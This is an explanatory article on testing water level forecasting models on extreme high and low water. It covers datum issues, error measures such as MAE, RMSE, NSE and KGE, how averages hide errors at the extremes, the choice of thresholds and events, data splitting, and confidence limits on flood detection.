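# Testing forecasting models on extreme high and low water levels

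## Water level forecasts and the usual measures of error

A water level forecast estimates how high the surface of a river, lake, wetland or coastal sea will be at a particular place and future time. Flood warning services, dam operators, shipping companies and park managers use these forecasts, and most of them care much more about unusually high or low water than about ordinary levels. The standard way to test a forecasting model is to average its errors over a long period, which can hide large errors during those extremes.

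### What a gauge records

A gauge records the height of the water surface above a fixed point, called the datum. Hydrologists call this height the water level, the stage or, in American usage, the gage height. The US Geological Survey (USGS) typically collects a reading every 15 minutes. At most river gauges the datum is arbitrary. Fahlquist and Hopkins (2021) explain in *Why we use gage height* that USGS usually picks a point below the lowest level expected at the site. The streambed would make a poor datum because the river erodes it in some years and deposits sediment on it in others. A reading is therefore not a depth, and two gauges that both read 9 feet may be in water of different depths.

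Surveyors also maintain datums that cover a whole country, so that people can compare water levels at different gauges. Florida uses two, the National Geodetic Vertical Datum of 1929 (NGVD29) and the North American Vertical Datum of 1988 (NAVD88). In south Florida they differ by 1 to 2 feet, depending on the place. USGS's *Explanations of Terms and Methods (for Water-Level Values)* gives the example of the Site 69 gauge, where the same water level, at noon on 16 January 2007, was 8.63 feet on NGVD29 and 6.97 feet on NAVD88.

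Discharge is the volume of water that passes a place in a given time. Water level is easier to measure continuously, so USGS measures the level and computes the discharge from it, using a relation worked out separately for each site. The two rise and fall together but not in proportion. Once a river leaves its banks it spreads sideways, and a large increase in discharge may then raise the level only a little. Zero discharge means no flow, whereas the zero of a water level is a reference height that someone chose. Hydrologists developed several of their favourite scores for discharge, and some of these work less well for water levels.

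In wetlands, a third quantity matters, the depth of water over the ground. It equals the water level minus the ground elevation, which nobody has surveyed at many gauges. For the Everglades, the large subtropical marsh in south Florida, USGS staff estimated the ground elevation by measuring the water depth in at least six spots around each gauge and subtracting each depth from the gauge reading.

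### Forecasts and the models that produce them

The lead time of a forecast is the time between when it is issued and the moment it predicts. Errors generally grow with lead time, so an error figure is hard to interpret without it. A "28-day error" can mean the error on the twenty-eighth day alone or the average over all the days up to it, and it helps to check which is meant because the average will usually be lower.

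A fair test at a given lead time also gives the model only the information a forecaster would have had on the day the forecast was issued. The usual problem is future rain. Developers often train and test river models on reconstructions of past weather, but in operation the models run on weather forecasts, which have their own errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) warns in *AIFL* (2026), its account of a new river model, that this change can significantly degrade a model's performance.

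A point forecast gives a single number, such as 7.2 feet next Tuesday. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values, often as an ensemble, a set of model runs that each describe one possible future. USGS's *EverForecast*, a tool for managers in the Everglades, produces both kinds of forecast for the following six months. It computes the most probable level for each day, then uses the past 20 years of records to generate 150 random simulations around it.

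Forecasters use four kinds of model. Physics-based models, such as the widely used river model HEC-RAS and those behind the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems, solve equations for the movement of water through a channel or landscape. Statistical models, such as EverForecast, project patterns in past records forward. Local machine-learning models are trained on data from the place in question and must be retrained when the place or set-up changes. Pre-trained time series models, the newest kind, are trained on huge collections of series from many fields and can be applied to a new gauge without further training. ECMWF's AIFL, which forecasts discharge, falls between the last two kinds because it was trained on more than 18,000 river basins around the world, which makes it neither local nor general-purpose.

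Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective are Large Time Series Models in Hydrology?*, compared twelve locally trained models with five pre-trained ones at five Everglades gauges. Each model used the previous 100 days of levels, flows, rainfall and evaporation data to forecast the next 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. A pre-trained model called Chronos performed much better than all the others. Of the other four pre-trained models, one roughly matched the better local models and three did much worse. The team's best guess is that Chronos did better because its training data included daily rain and temperature records from American weather stations, while the other models' training data did not.

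### Four measures of error

Almost every paper on the subject reports one or more of four measures. *Deep Learning Models for Flood Predictions in South Florida* (2023), which compares HEC-RAS with machine-learning models, uses all four and notes that machine-learning researchers favour the first two below, while hydrologists favour the other two. A made-up four-day record shows how each one works.

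| Day | Observed level (ft) | Forecast level (ft) | Error (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

In the formulas, $y_i$ is the observed level on day $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast, $\bar{y}$ the mean of the observed levels and $N$ the number of days.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, whatever its direction:

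$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

Here the sizes are 0, 0, 1 and 2 feet.
Their average is 3/4, so the MAE is 0.75 feet.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives large errors more weight:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{N}}$$

The squares are 0, 0, 1 and 4, with an average of 1.25.
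The square root of that is 1.12 feet.

If the forecast had been wrong by 0.75 feet on each of the four days, the MAE would be the same, but the RMSE would drop to 0.75 feet. An RMSE far above the MAE is therefore a sign that a few large errors make up much of the total error.

Both measures are in feet or metres, which makes them easy to read, but they depend on the test period as much as on the model. In the Everglades comparison, Chronos had an MAE of 0.088 feet at 28 days, over a test period from late January to late August 2024. *Retrieval-Augmented Foundation Models for Water Level Prediction in the Everglades* (Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, used the same five gauges but tested from mid-May to the end of December 2024. There, the MAE of Chronos at 28 days was 0.200 feet, more than twice as large, probably because the weather and water management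 were different. For two of the locally trained models, iTransformer and KAN, the two papers report errors identical to three decimal places despite the different test dates, so I would not rely on the follow-up's comparisons between those two models and Chronos.

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares the model with a very simple rival, a constant forecast equal to the mean of the observations:

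$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The squared errors of the forecast add up to 5, and those of the constant forecast of 4 feet add up to 14. The NSE is 1 − 5/14, or 0.64.

A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and anything below 0 is worse than the constant forecast. The constant forecast is easy to beat wherever the water follows a strong seasonal cycle. The score also depends on how much the water level varies. The same four errors would give an NSE of 0.96 at a gauge where the sum in the denominator was 140. Williams (2025) objected that NSE and KGE, a newer related score, conflate a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) call these concerns valid in *Comment on Williams (2025)*.

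The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) combines three comparisons between forecasts and observations:

$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the linear correlation between the forecasts and the observations, $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and $\beta$ is the mean of the forecasts divided by the mean of the observations. All three equal 1 for a perfect forecast.

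In the example, $r$ is 0.82, $\alpha$ is 0.69 and $\beta$ is 0.94, which gives a KGE of 0.64. The low $\alpha$ means that the forecasts varied too little.

NSE and KGE agree here by coincidence. In *Inherent benchmark or not?*, Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) took measured flows from several American rivers and added a constant to each series. The result had an NSE of −0.95 and a KGE of 0.61 for one river, and an NSE of 0.96 and a KGE of 0.03 for another. They also showed that a constant forecast of the mean has a KGE of about −0.41, not 0, so a forecast with a slightly negative KGE can still be better than the mean. They advise comparing the score with a suitable, named benchmark instead of relying on a general idea of what a good KGE is.

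For water levels, KGE has a further weakness: $\beta$ is a ratio of two means, so it depends on the datum. If a forecast for the same four days is 1 foot too high each day, the forecast mean is 5 feet and the observed mean is 4 feet, so $\beta$ is 1.25 and the KGE is 0.75. Lowering the datum by 10 feet changes the means to 15 and 14 feet and raises the KGE to 0.93, although the forecast is no better. MAE, RMSE and NSE do not change, since they use only differences between levels.

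### Why a percentage error of a water level means little

Percentage errors have the same weakness in a worse form. A percentage error divides the error by the observed value, and Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, point out that this makes sense only for data with a meaningful zero. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that percentage errors are meaningless for temperatures in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit because the zero is arbitrary. Water levels are also measured from an arbitrary zero, so the same objection applies to them.

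Bassah, Corzo Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting water levels using the ConvLSTM algorithm in the Everglades, USA*, trained a single neural network to forecast levels two days ahead over about 9,138 square kilometres. Their ConvLSTM network uses patterns across both space and time. The data ran from January 2002 to May 2023. They compared it with two smaller networks, each built for one gauge, and found about the same accuracy, with mean absolute relative errors between 0.38% and 1.4% at the selected gauges.

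The forecasts may well be good, but those percentages cannot establish that, because they depend on the datum from which the water level is measured. At Site 69, the same reading is 8.63 feet on the older datum and 6.97 feet on the newer one, so an error of 1.4% is 0.12 feet on the older datum and just under 0.10 feet on the newer. A fixed error of 0.1 feet is 1.2% on the older datum and 1.4% on the newer. The same error would be under 0.1% if the datum were 100 feet lower, and the percentage would be undefined if the datum were exactly at the water surface.

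A change of datum can even reverse the ranking of two models. For example, suppose the observed levels on two days are 2 and 7 feet. Model A is off by 1 foot on the low day, model B is off by 2 feet on the high day, and both are otherwise exact. Their mean percentage errors are 25% and 14%, so B looks better. If the datum is lowered by 100 feet, the errors become 0.49% and 0.93%, so A looks better. Errors in feet or metres are a better basis for judging a model on high and low water because they don't depend on the datum.

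Measuring errors in feet still requires every record to use the same datum. Rangaraj and colleagues first converted all their levels to NGVD29. Without that step, some levels could have been off by 1 to 2 feet, more than ten times the average error of Chronos at seven days.

### Who bears the cost of an error

At high water the main danger is flooding. The US National Weather Service sets a flood stage for many gauges, the level at which overflowing water begins to cause damage nearby. Emergency responders use gauge levels to decide when to close a road, and ranchers use them to decide when to move livestock. If the forecast is too low, they act late. A dam operator has to decide how much water to release before a flood arrives. A forecast that is too low can leave the reservoir without enough room for the floodwater, and one that is too high may lead the operator to release stored water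 for a flood that never comes.

Low water affects different people than high water does. A barge loaded for the forecast depth can run aground if the river is shallower than predicted, and *A Hybrid Convolutional Neural Network for Multi Station Water Level Prediction* gives navigation as a main reason for forecasting levels, alongside flood risk. Farmers who irrigate from a stream and towns that draw drinking water from a river need to know when the level will fall below their intakes.

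Both high and low water can harm wetlands. In the Everglades, high water between July and mid-September can flood alligator nests while the eggs are incubating. When the marsh dries out, the small fish that wading birds and alligators eat lose their habitat. EverForecast therefore feeds its water level forecasts into models of a dozen animals or groups of animals, whose needs often conflict.

For most of these users, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. A forecast that is 1 foot too low is dangerous on a rising river but only cautious for a barge captain in a drought, yet MAE and RMSE count the error the same in both cases.

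## How a good average hides bad forecasts of extremes

Suppose a river gauge has a record of 1,000 days. The water level is ordinary on 950 of them, very high on 25 and very low on 25. Two models forecast the level for each day. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each model's error is the same size on all days of the same kind.

| Kind of day | Number of days | Error of model A | Error of model B |
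|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 5 cm | 7 cm |
| High | 25 | 60 cm too low | 20 cm too low |
| Low | 25 | 30 cm too high | 10 cm too high |

B's errors at the extremes are a third as large as A's, so anyone who needs flood warnings or has to load a barge in a drought would choose B. But A looks slightly better on MAE, at 7.0 cm compared with 7.4 cm for B.

### Rare days carry little weight

The MAE of the whole record is an average of the errors on the three kinds of day, and the weight of each is its share of the record. For model A:

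$$\mathrm{MAE} = 0.95 \times 5 + 0.025 \times 60 + 0.025 \times 30 = 7.0 \text{ cm}$$

The high days make up only 2.5% of the record, so an extra 10 cm of error on each would raise the MAE by 0.25 cm. Reducing the average error on ordinary days by less than 0.3 cm would cancel that increase.

The mean error hides even more, because positive and negative errors cancel. If A's ordinary forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, its mean error over the whole record is −0.75 cm. A model that is far too low in floods and too high in droughts can therefore seem almost unbiased.

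RMSE reflects large errors better because it squares each error, so an error of 60 cm counts 144 times as much as one of 5 cm. The RMSE is 11.7 cm for A and 7.7 cm for B.

However, this depends on how many extreme days the test period contains. In a calmer record, with 5 high days, 5 low days and 990 ordinary ones, the RMSE is 6.9 cm for A and 7.1 cm for B. A now looks better on both measures, although neither model has changed.

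### A wide range of levels raises the NSE

If the levels at the gauge have a standard deviation of 50 cm, the NSE's baseline forecast, which always predicts the mean level, has a mean squared error of 50², or 2,500 cm². Model A's mean squared error is about 136 cm², so its NSE is 1 − 136/2,500, or 0.95. Model B's NSE is 0.98.

Both are excellent by the usual standards. In *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA*, Newman, Clark and colleagues (2015) took an NSE of 0.8 as a sign of reasonably good performance. Yet A is 60 cm too low in every flood. Its NSE is high because the constant forecast is so poor at a gauge where the level varies this much.

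A regular seasonal cycle makes a high score even easier to achieve. *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes* (Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) splits records of river discharge into a seasonal cycle, slower changes such as an unusually wet summer, and irregular short-term variation. It shows that the overall NSE is an average of the NSEs of these components, each weighted by its share of the total variance.

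On the Candeias River in Brazil, the seasonal cycle accounts for 86% of the variance. A forecast that gave only the average discharge for each calendar day would score about 0.86 there, but it would contain no information about whether this year's flood will be worse than usual.

In the preprint of the same study, Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2025) tested such calendar forecasts at 20,338 gauges, predicting each year from the other years. The median NSE was only 0.11, but the NSE was above 0.5 at 10% of the gauges and above 0.8 at some arctic, alpine and tropical gauges.

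They also compared 18 existing river models. Every model had a higher overall NSE in strongly seasonal rivers than in other rivers, but most were worse there at simulating year-to-year differences. Their simulations of each year's lowest flows, for example, were substantially worse. Two of the exceptions were designed for alpine rivers and include glaciers.

Floods and droughts are often departures from the normal season, so a model that predicts the normal season well may still predict them badly. In a strongly seasonal river or wetland, the calendar forecast, which predicts the usual level for the time of year, is harder to beat than the constant mean.

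Williams, who objects to NSE and KGE, recommends using RMSE and MAE instead. Clark and colleagues reply that this would not solve the problem, because RMSE and MAE also mix differences in accuracy between places with differences in how much the flow varies. I think they are right that changing the measure is not enough. Model A has the lower MAE in the 1,000-day example, and in the calmer version it has the lower RMSE too.

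### NSE on high or low days alone

One remedy is to recompute the score on the extreme days only. This works for MAE and RMSE, but it makes NSE hard to interpret.

Suppose the levels on the 25 low days have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The NSE for those days compares the model with a constant forecast of their mean, which nobody could have issued in advance because it requires knowing which days would be low. That forecast has a mean squared error of 100 cm². Model A's is 900 cm², so its NSE is −8. Model B's NSE is 0, although its forecasts are only 10 cm off.

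The −8 and the 0.95 for the whole record describe the same model, but they are not comparable because they are measured against different constant forecasts. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) note in *The divide and measure nonconformity* that NSE tends to be low for low flows because their mean is already a good estimate of them.

They also describe how a model's NSE can be higher over two periods combined than over either one. In their opening example, a model has an NSE of 0.77 over one period and 0.75 during a large flood that follows, but 0.80 over the two together.

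In an invented example, the observed levels are 10 and 30 cm on two low days and 110 and 130 cm on two high days, and every forecast is off by 5 cm. The NSE is 0.75 for each pair but 0.99 for all four days together. This is because the NSE compares the forecast errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the mean observed level. Each pair's mean is only 10 cm from its observations, but the four-day mean of 70 cm is 40 or 60 cm from every observation, so the same 5 cm errors are much smaller by comparison.

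In general, if a record is divided into groups of days,

$$\mathrm{NSE}_{\text{all}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k E_k}{\sum_k V_k + D}$$

Here $E_k$ is the sum of squared errors in group $k$, and $V_k$ is the sum of squared differences between the observed levels in that group and the group's own mean. $D$ is the variation between the group means, which enters the overall score but not the score of any single group. Since $D$ is never negative, the overall NSE cannot be lower than the worst group's, but it can be higher than the best group's.

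Klotz and colleagues checked this with the discharge record of Priest Brook, a stream in Massachusetts. They built artificial simulations with an NSE of 0.5 on low flows and varied the NSE on high flows. The overall NSE was often higher than both values and never lower than both. The gap was largest when 90% of the days counted as low flow, which is close to the usual share in tests of flood forecasts.

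The effect also appeared in a real model. In one dry river basin, the model's overall NSE was above 0.7, but its NSE was below 0 in four individual years and below −0.5 in two of those. Most of this drop came from changes in the benchmark against which NSE compares the model, not from worse simulations.

One solution is to divide every group's mean squared error by the same fixed number. Klotz and colleagues suggest the variance of the observations in the training period, the part of the record used to fit the model. If that variance is 2,500 in the 1,000-day example, model A scores 0.99 on ordinary days, −0.44 on high days and 0.64 on low days. The average of these scores, weighted by the number of days in each group, is 0.95, the same as the overall score.

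Klotz and colleagues offer this version as an aid to thinking, not as a replacement for NSE. It can still mislead, because 0.64 sounds respectable for a model that is 30 cm too high on days when the level varies by only about 10 cm. For water levels, reporting the MAE or RMSE in centimetres for each group of days is simpler, since neither depends on a comparison with the mean.

### A few flood days can decide the score

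Squared errors can also give extreme days too much influence. Suppose model B misses one of its 25 high days by 3 metres instead of 20 cm, and everything else stays the same. Its RMSE rises from 7.7 to 12.2 cm, which is worse than A's 11.7 cm. That one day accounts for 61% of B's total squared error, but B is still much closer than A on the other 49 extreme days.

A 3-metre miss might well be a good reason to reject a model. But the new ranking is based on a single day, which is very little evidence of how the two models would do in the next flood.

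Real records have the same problem. In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) found substantial uncertainty in both NSE and KGE in a large sample of river basins. The squared errors had heavy tails, meaning that very large values were common enough that a few days strongly influenced the score.

Newman and colleagues fitted a river model to 671 basins, using about 5,500 daily discharge values for each fit. US National Weather Service forecasters use the same type of model. In the median basin, the 10 days with the largest errors accounted for 33% of the total squared error, and the 100 worst days for 70%. In 15 basins, a single day accounted for at least half.

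These figures are for discharge. The concentration is probably weaker for water levels at many gauges, because the level rises more slowly once a river overflows its banks.

Newman and colleagues' model underestimated high flows in nearly all the basins during the fitting period, even though it was fitted mainly to a few flood days. Models fitted to squared errors tend to do this.

A squared measure gives low water little weight because errors there are usually smaller. NeuralHydrology's *The persistence of errors* (2023) describes a typical pattern of small, highly correlated errors at low flows and large, random errors at high flows. Correlated here means that a model that is too high today will probably be too high tomorrow.

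For example, a forecast that is 10 cm too high on 100 days of low water adds 100 × 10², or 10,000, to the sum of squared errors. A forecast that is 1 metre too low on a single flood day adds the same amount. The two therefore have the same effect on the RMSE, even though a shipping company would have overestimated the depth for more than three months in the first case. In the MAE, the low-water period would count ten times as much as the flood day.

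A ranking of models is not reliable if it depends on a single day. A simple check is to leave out the worst day and compute the score again. In the example with the 3-metre miss, this brings B's RMSE back down to 7.7 cm and puts B ahead of A again.

The software *Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, which accompanies a study by Clark, Vogel and colleagues, makes such checks systematic. It uses the jackknife, which recomputes a score with one part of the data left out at a time, and the bootstrap, which recomputes it on many new samples drawn at random from the original data. For water levels, leaving out or drawing whole floods or years is safer than using single days, because errors on neighbouring days are often related.

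### Errors in both tails of sea level forecasts

Tests of sea level models have begun to report errors at the extremes separately. *Flo* (2026) compares its storm surge model with measurements of the surge, the part of the sea level that remains after subtracting the tide. To remove the many ordinary hours that dominate an average, it then repeats the comparison without the times when the surge was within 10 cm of zero, and again without those when it was within 30 cm.

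The team notes that RMSE is commonly higher where surges are larger, so they also divided the errors at each station by the standard deviation of the surge there to make stations easier to compare. But their method averages the errors for high and low surges of the same size together, so a model that is good at high water and bad at low water could look mediocre at both.

*A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (Zu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of high and low sea levels separately. It compared three AI models, Wenhai, Skyocean and ST-base, in the north-western Pacific. Each model made a forecast every day from 1 January to 30 April 2026 (120 days), for one to seven days ahead. A sea level counted as extreme if it was in the highest or lowest 10% for that place and time of year, based on 30 years of satellite data.

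The RMSE was generally higher in both tails than for all cases together, and generally higher for low sea levels than for high ones. The team found the same pattern for sea temperature, with generally larger errors for cold extremes than for warm ones. They present these results mainly as curves of error against lead time, which show the direction of the differences but not their exact size.

It isn't clear why low sea levels were harder to forecast. AI models trained on squared error tend to produce forecasts that are too close to the average, which would make them too high at low sea levels. But all three models forecast sea levels that were too low on average, so they may instead have forecast the lows too low. RMSE doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, but the mean error for low sea levels alone would.

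The team scored the forecasts against both AVISO, a map that merges measurements from several satellites, and SWOT, a satellite that measures wide strips of ocean in finer detail. Skyocean's errors at extreme sea levels were substantially larger against SWOT than against AVISO. Skyocean was trained on AVISO data and started its forecasts from it, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from its similarity to AVISO. However, Zu and colleagues warn that the different resolution of the two data sets also affects the errors.

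Skyocean's forecasts were smoother than the real ocean too. At scales below 70 km, it had a lower RMSE than ST-base against SWOT, but much less of the variation the satellite measured. ST-base kept more of that variation but probably misplaced some features slightly. If a model forecasts an eddy (a rotating body of water that raises or lowers the sea surface) 50 km from its true position, RMSE counts the mistake twice, once where the eddy was and once where the model put it. A model that forecasts no eddy makes only the first error, so it can have a better average despite missing the extreme.

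The comparison is good evidence that an overall RMSE can hide larger errors in both tails, but it is weaker evidence about rare floods. It covers one region and four months outside the main typhoon season. The highest and lowest 10% include many fairly moderate levels, and daily averages can smooth out a storm surge that lasts only a few hours.

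## Choosing thresholds and counting the extremes

With a real record, testers have to decide what level counts as high water, which days belong to the same flood and which years to keep for the test. These decisions can change which model looks best, so testers should make them and write them down before computing any score. Otherwise they could easily settle on a threshold that favours the model they prefer.

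### Four kinds of threshold

A percentile is the easiest threshold to compute. The water is above the 95th percentile 5% of the time, or about 18 days in an average year, so even a few years of data contain a fair number of cases. *Multi-Source Dynamic Graph Learning for Compound-Flood Forecasting in Managed Coastal Systems* (You, Woods and Wu, 2026) uses the 95th percentile to test hourly forecasts at several hundred gauges in South Florida. For one test period and a lead time of three days, the paper repeats the test with the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, and its model ranks first each time. This check is worth copying because a ranking that changes between the 90th and 95th percentiles is sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

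The weakness of a percentile threshold is that it isn't based on damage. In a deep canal, the highest 5% of levels may all be harmless.

Official warning stages are closer to what users care about. *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings* (Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf, 2025) describes the three stages used in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Streams begin to overflow at the first stage, single properties are in danger at the second, and flooding threatens built-up areas on a larger scale at the third. Where no authority has set a stage for low water, the level at which barges must carry less or a town's intake runs dry can serve as the threshold.

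However, some rivers reach their official stages much more often than others. One river may reach flood stage every spring and another once in 15 years, so the same test period can contain ten floods at one gauge and none at another.

A return period is a direct measure of how rare a water level is. The water has a 1% chance of reaching the 100-year level in any one year. Rhineland-Palatinate, which borders North Rhine-Westphalia, bases its warnings on floods with return periods of 2, 10, 20 and 50 years. Hydrologists usually estimate these levels by fitting a probability distribution to the highest value of each year. For low water, they can use the lowest value of each year.

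Long return periods require extrapolation. *Hapi* (2026), which tests a machine-learning model for river forecasts, takes its thresholds from 44 years of annual maxima in the Global Flood Awareness System. Estimating the 100-year level means extrapolating to 2.3 times the length of that record, and the 500-year level to 11 times. The main results therefore stop at the 100-year level.

Such floods are also unlikely to occur in the test period. At a single gauge, the chance of at least one 100-year flood in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For a 10-year flood, it is 65%.

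Finally, a tester can use the highest or lowest level on record. This is easy to explain to the public, but its meaning depends on how long the gauge has existed. *NRFA Peak Flow Dataset Version 15* (Turner, Suman and colleagues, 2026), the notes to the UK's national archive of flood flows, lists 24 stations where the flow set a new record between October 2024 and September 2025. The highest flow rose by 1% at Monachyle Burn in Scotland, where the data covered 12 years, and by 49% on the River Tame at Portwood, where they covered 81 years.

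If floods have no trend, the chance that the latest of $n$ years has the highest flood is $1/n$. That is 8% for the Scottish stream and 1.2% for the Tame, so a "record flood" at a new gauge may be a fairly ordinary one.

For most tests, a good choice is to use both an official stage, or another level at which harm begins, and a percentile that the water passes often enough to give a usable number of cases. Return periods and records are more useful for labeling individual events than as thresholds for computing averages.

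### One threshold per gauge and per tail

Each gauge needs its own thresholds because each has its own datum and range of levels. High and low water also need separate thresholds because river levels usually have a long upper tail and a short lower one. Suppose the mean level is 2.0 metres, the standard deviation is 0.8 metres and the river has never fallen below 1.1 metres. A threshold of two standard deviations above the mean, 3.6 metres, may work well for floods. But two standard deviations below the mean is 0.4 metres, so no level on record would count as low water, whereas some would with a threshold at the 5th percentile.

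Percentiles should come from data before the test period. If they come from the test period itself, 5% of the days will count as high water even if the whole period was a drought. With a threshold from earlier years, a dry test period will have few high-water days or none, and readers can see that the model was barely tested on floods. You et al. followed this rule, computing each station's threshold from its training data alone.

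### Thresholds that follow the season or a trend

A fixed threshold suits harm that begins at the same water level all year, such as flooding in a house. But in a strongly seasonal river or wetland, nearly all the days above a fixed threshold fall in the wet season, and even a forecast based only on the date gets many of them roughly right. A seasonal threshold is a harder test because it picks out levels that are unusual for the date.

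Zu and colleagues set the thresholds for their sea level comparison in this way, repeating four steps for each place and calendar day:

1. Fit a straight line through the 30 values for that calendar day, one from each year of the record, and subtract it.
2. Pool what remains with the values from the five days before and the five days after. This gives 30 × 11, or 330, values.
3. Take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the pool.
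4. Add the straight line back, so that the thresholds rise or fall with the long-term trend.

The 11-day window matters because 30 values are too few for a stable percentile. Only three of them would lie beyond each threshold.

Seasonal thresholds can produce odd results if the user's problem is not seasonal. A "low" level in the wet season may be higher than a "high" one in the dry season, and therefore deep enough for barges. For alligator nests in the Everglades, the best choice is probably a fixed threshold applied only during the incubation season.

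Trends are common enough to need a check. Turner and colleagues tested for them at 749 UK stations with at least 27 years of usable annual maximum flows. They found a significant rise at 23% of stations and a significant fall at 2%. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce a significant rise at about 2.5% of stations and a significant fall at about another 2.5%.

Whether to adjust the threshold for a trend depends on the purpose. If the sea is rising against a wall of fixed height, more days with water above the wall are a real increase in danger, so the threshold should stay fixed. An adjusted threshold is better for testing whether a model can forecast departures from the new normal water level.

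A straight line is the wrong adjustment if the level changed suddenly. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* (2020) examined annual flood peaks at several river stations and found a significant step in the mean at two of them, both in high mountains, with no significant trend after the step. It lists dams and reservoirs as a possible cause of such shifts. If a new dam lowered floods by a metre 15 years ago, a fitted line would keep falling through the test period and set the threshold too low. Using only the years since the dam opened avoids this. A gauge whose datum has moved shows the same kind of step, so the station's history is worth checking first.

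### From days to events

A flood that stays above the threshold for ten days is one event. The forecasts for those days share the same rain, the same state of the river and often the same mistake, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate floods.

To count events, a tester needs one rule for how long the water must stay beyond the threshold and another for how long it must return to normal before a new event begins. A study by You and colleagues required at least three hours above the threshold and merged periods no more than six hours apart. Suppose the threshold is 5.0 metres and the levels on six consecutive days are 5.2, 5.6, 5.1, 4.9, 5.3 and 4.4 metres. These levels count as two floods, or as one if the tester merges periods up to two days apart.

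The right gap depends on the river. Six hours may be enough in a small canal, but on a large river two peaks several days apart can come from the same storm. The gap should also be at least as long as the lead time, because seven-day forecasts for two peaks three days apart are based on much of the same information.

Overlapping forecasts also make it easy to miscount floods. You et al. evaluated a forecast issued every 24 hours and matched observed with predicted episodes within each one. A seven-day forecast overlaps with the next six, so a single flood can enter the score seven times or more. This is reasonable for averaging performance over lead times, but the number of matched episodes is not the number of floods.

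One flood can also pass several gauges. *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models* (2026) describes a flood in a river network near Preston that peaked at two gauges on 13 November 1994 and at a third the next day. A table of daily values would split this flood over two rows. To prevent this, the study takes the highest-ranked event, places a time window around it and uses each gauge's peak within that window. Matching the peaks reduced 15,459 observations to 2,582.

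Some waters change too slowly for any of these rules to produce many events. The UK archive publishes no list of separate flood peaks for some stations, mostly on rivers fed by groundwater from chalk. High water in a large wetland can last a whole season, and low water on a river can continue from one summer to the next. For these waters, the practical unit to count is the season or the year. The 211-day Everglades test, for instance, covers less than one annual cycle, however many daily forecasts it contains.

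### Splitting the data

The usual approach is to train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. Splitting the days at random is a serious mistake, because the test is far too easy if day 4 of a flood is in the training data and day 5 is in the test data.

A split by date can still leave the test period without a flood or without a drought. Before training any models, the tester should use a provisional threshold to list the high and low events in the whole record, then look for a date between events that leaves several of each kind on both sides. The tester can use the observed levels to choose this date as long as nobody has seen how the models perform on either side.

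In a short record there may be no such date. The alternative is cross-validation, which divides the record into several parts and holds out one part at a time, so that every event is used for testing once. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), which describes an AI agent for flood forecasting, did this with 129 floods from 1995 to 2024. It sorted the floods into five types and assigned them in turn to five groups, so that each group had about the same mix. When the agent worked on one group, it could look up past cases only from outside that group.

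To test both tails, the tester can split whole years in the same way. Each year is classed as having extreme high water, extreme low water, both or neither, and the tester then divides each group proportionally between the training and test sets.

In cross-validation, the model trains partly on years that come after the test period. If the river has changed, the result may be too favourable, so it makes sense to keep the most recent years for a final test of a model trained only on earlier years. Training examples can also overlap with the held-out data. In the Everglades comparison, which used 100 days of input and 28 days of forecast, a careful tester would discard every training example whose 128 days include any held-out days.

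Some studies have good reasons to reverse the order. In *Multi-site modelling and reconstruction of past extreme skew surges*, Huet, Naveau and Sabourin (2026) wanted to estimate storm surges on the French Atlantic coast from before some of the tide gauges existed, so they trained their models on the most recent years and tested them on the earliest. For the gauge at Port Tudy, they split the data at the end of 1999. A forecasting model needs the opposite order because it has to predict future water levels.

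### What a few floods can prove

Suppose the test period contains five independent floods and the model forecast all five. If the model's true miss rate is $p$, its chance of catching $n$ floods in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five floods this gives 0.45. A model that misses 45% of floods would still catch all five in one test out of 20, so catching all five does not rule out a miss rate that high.

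| Floods in the test, none missed | Upper 95% limit of the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The approximation $3/n$ is good above about 20 floods. To show that a model misses fewer than one flood in 20, we need 59 independent floods without a miss, which is more than most gauges have recorded.

If the model missed $k$ of the $n$ floods, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

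$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

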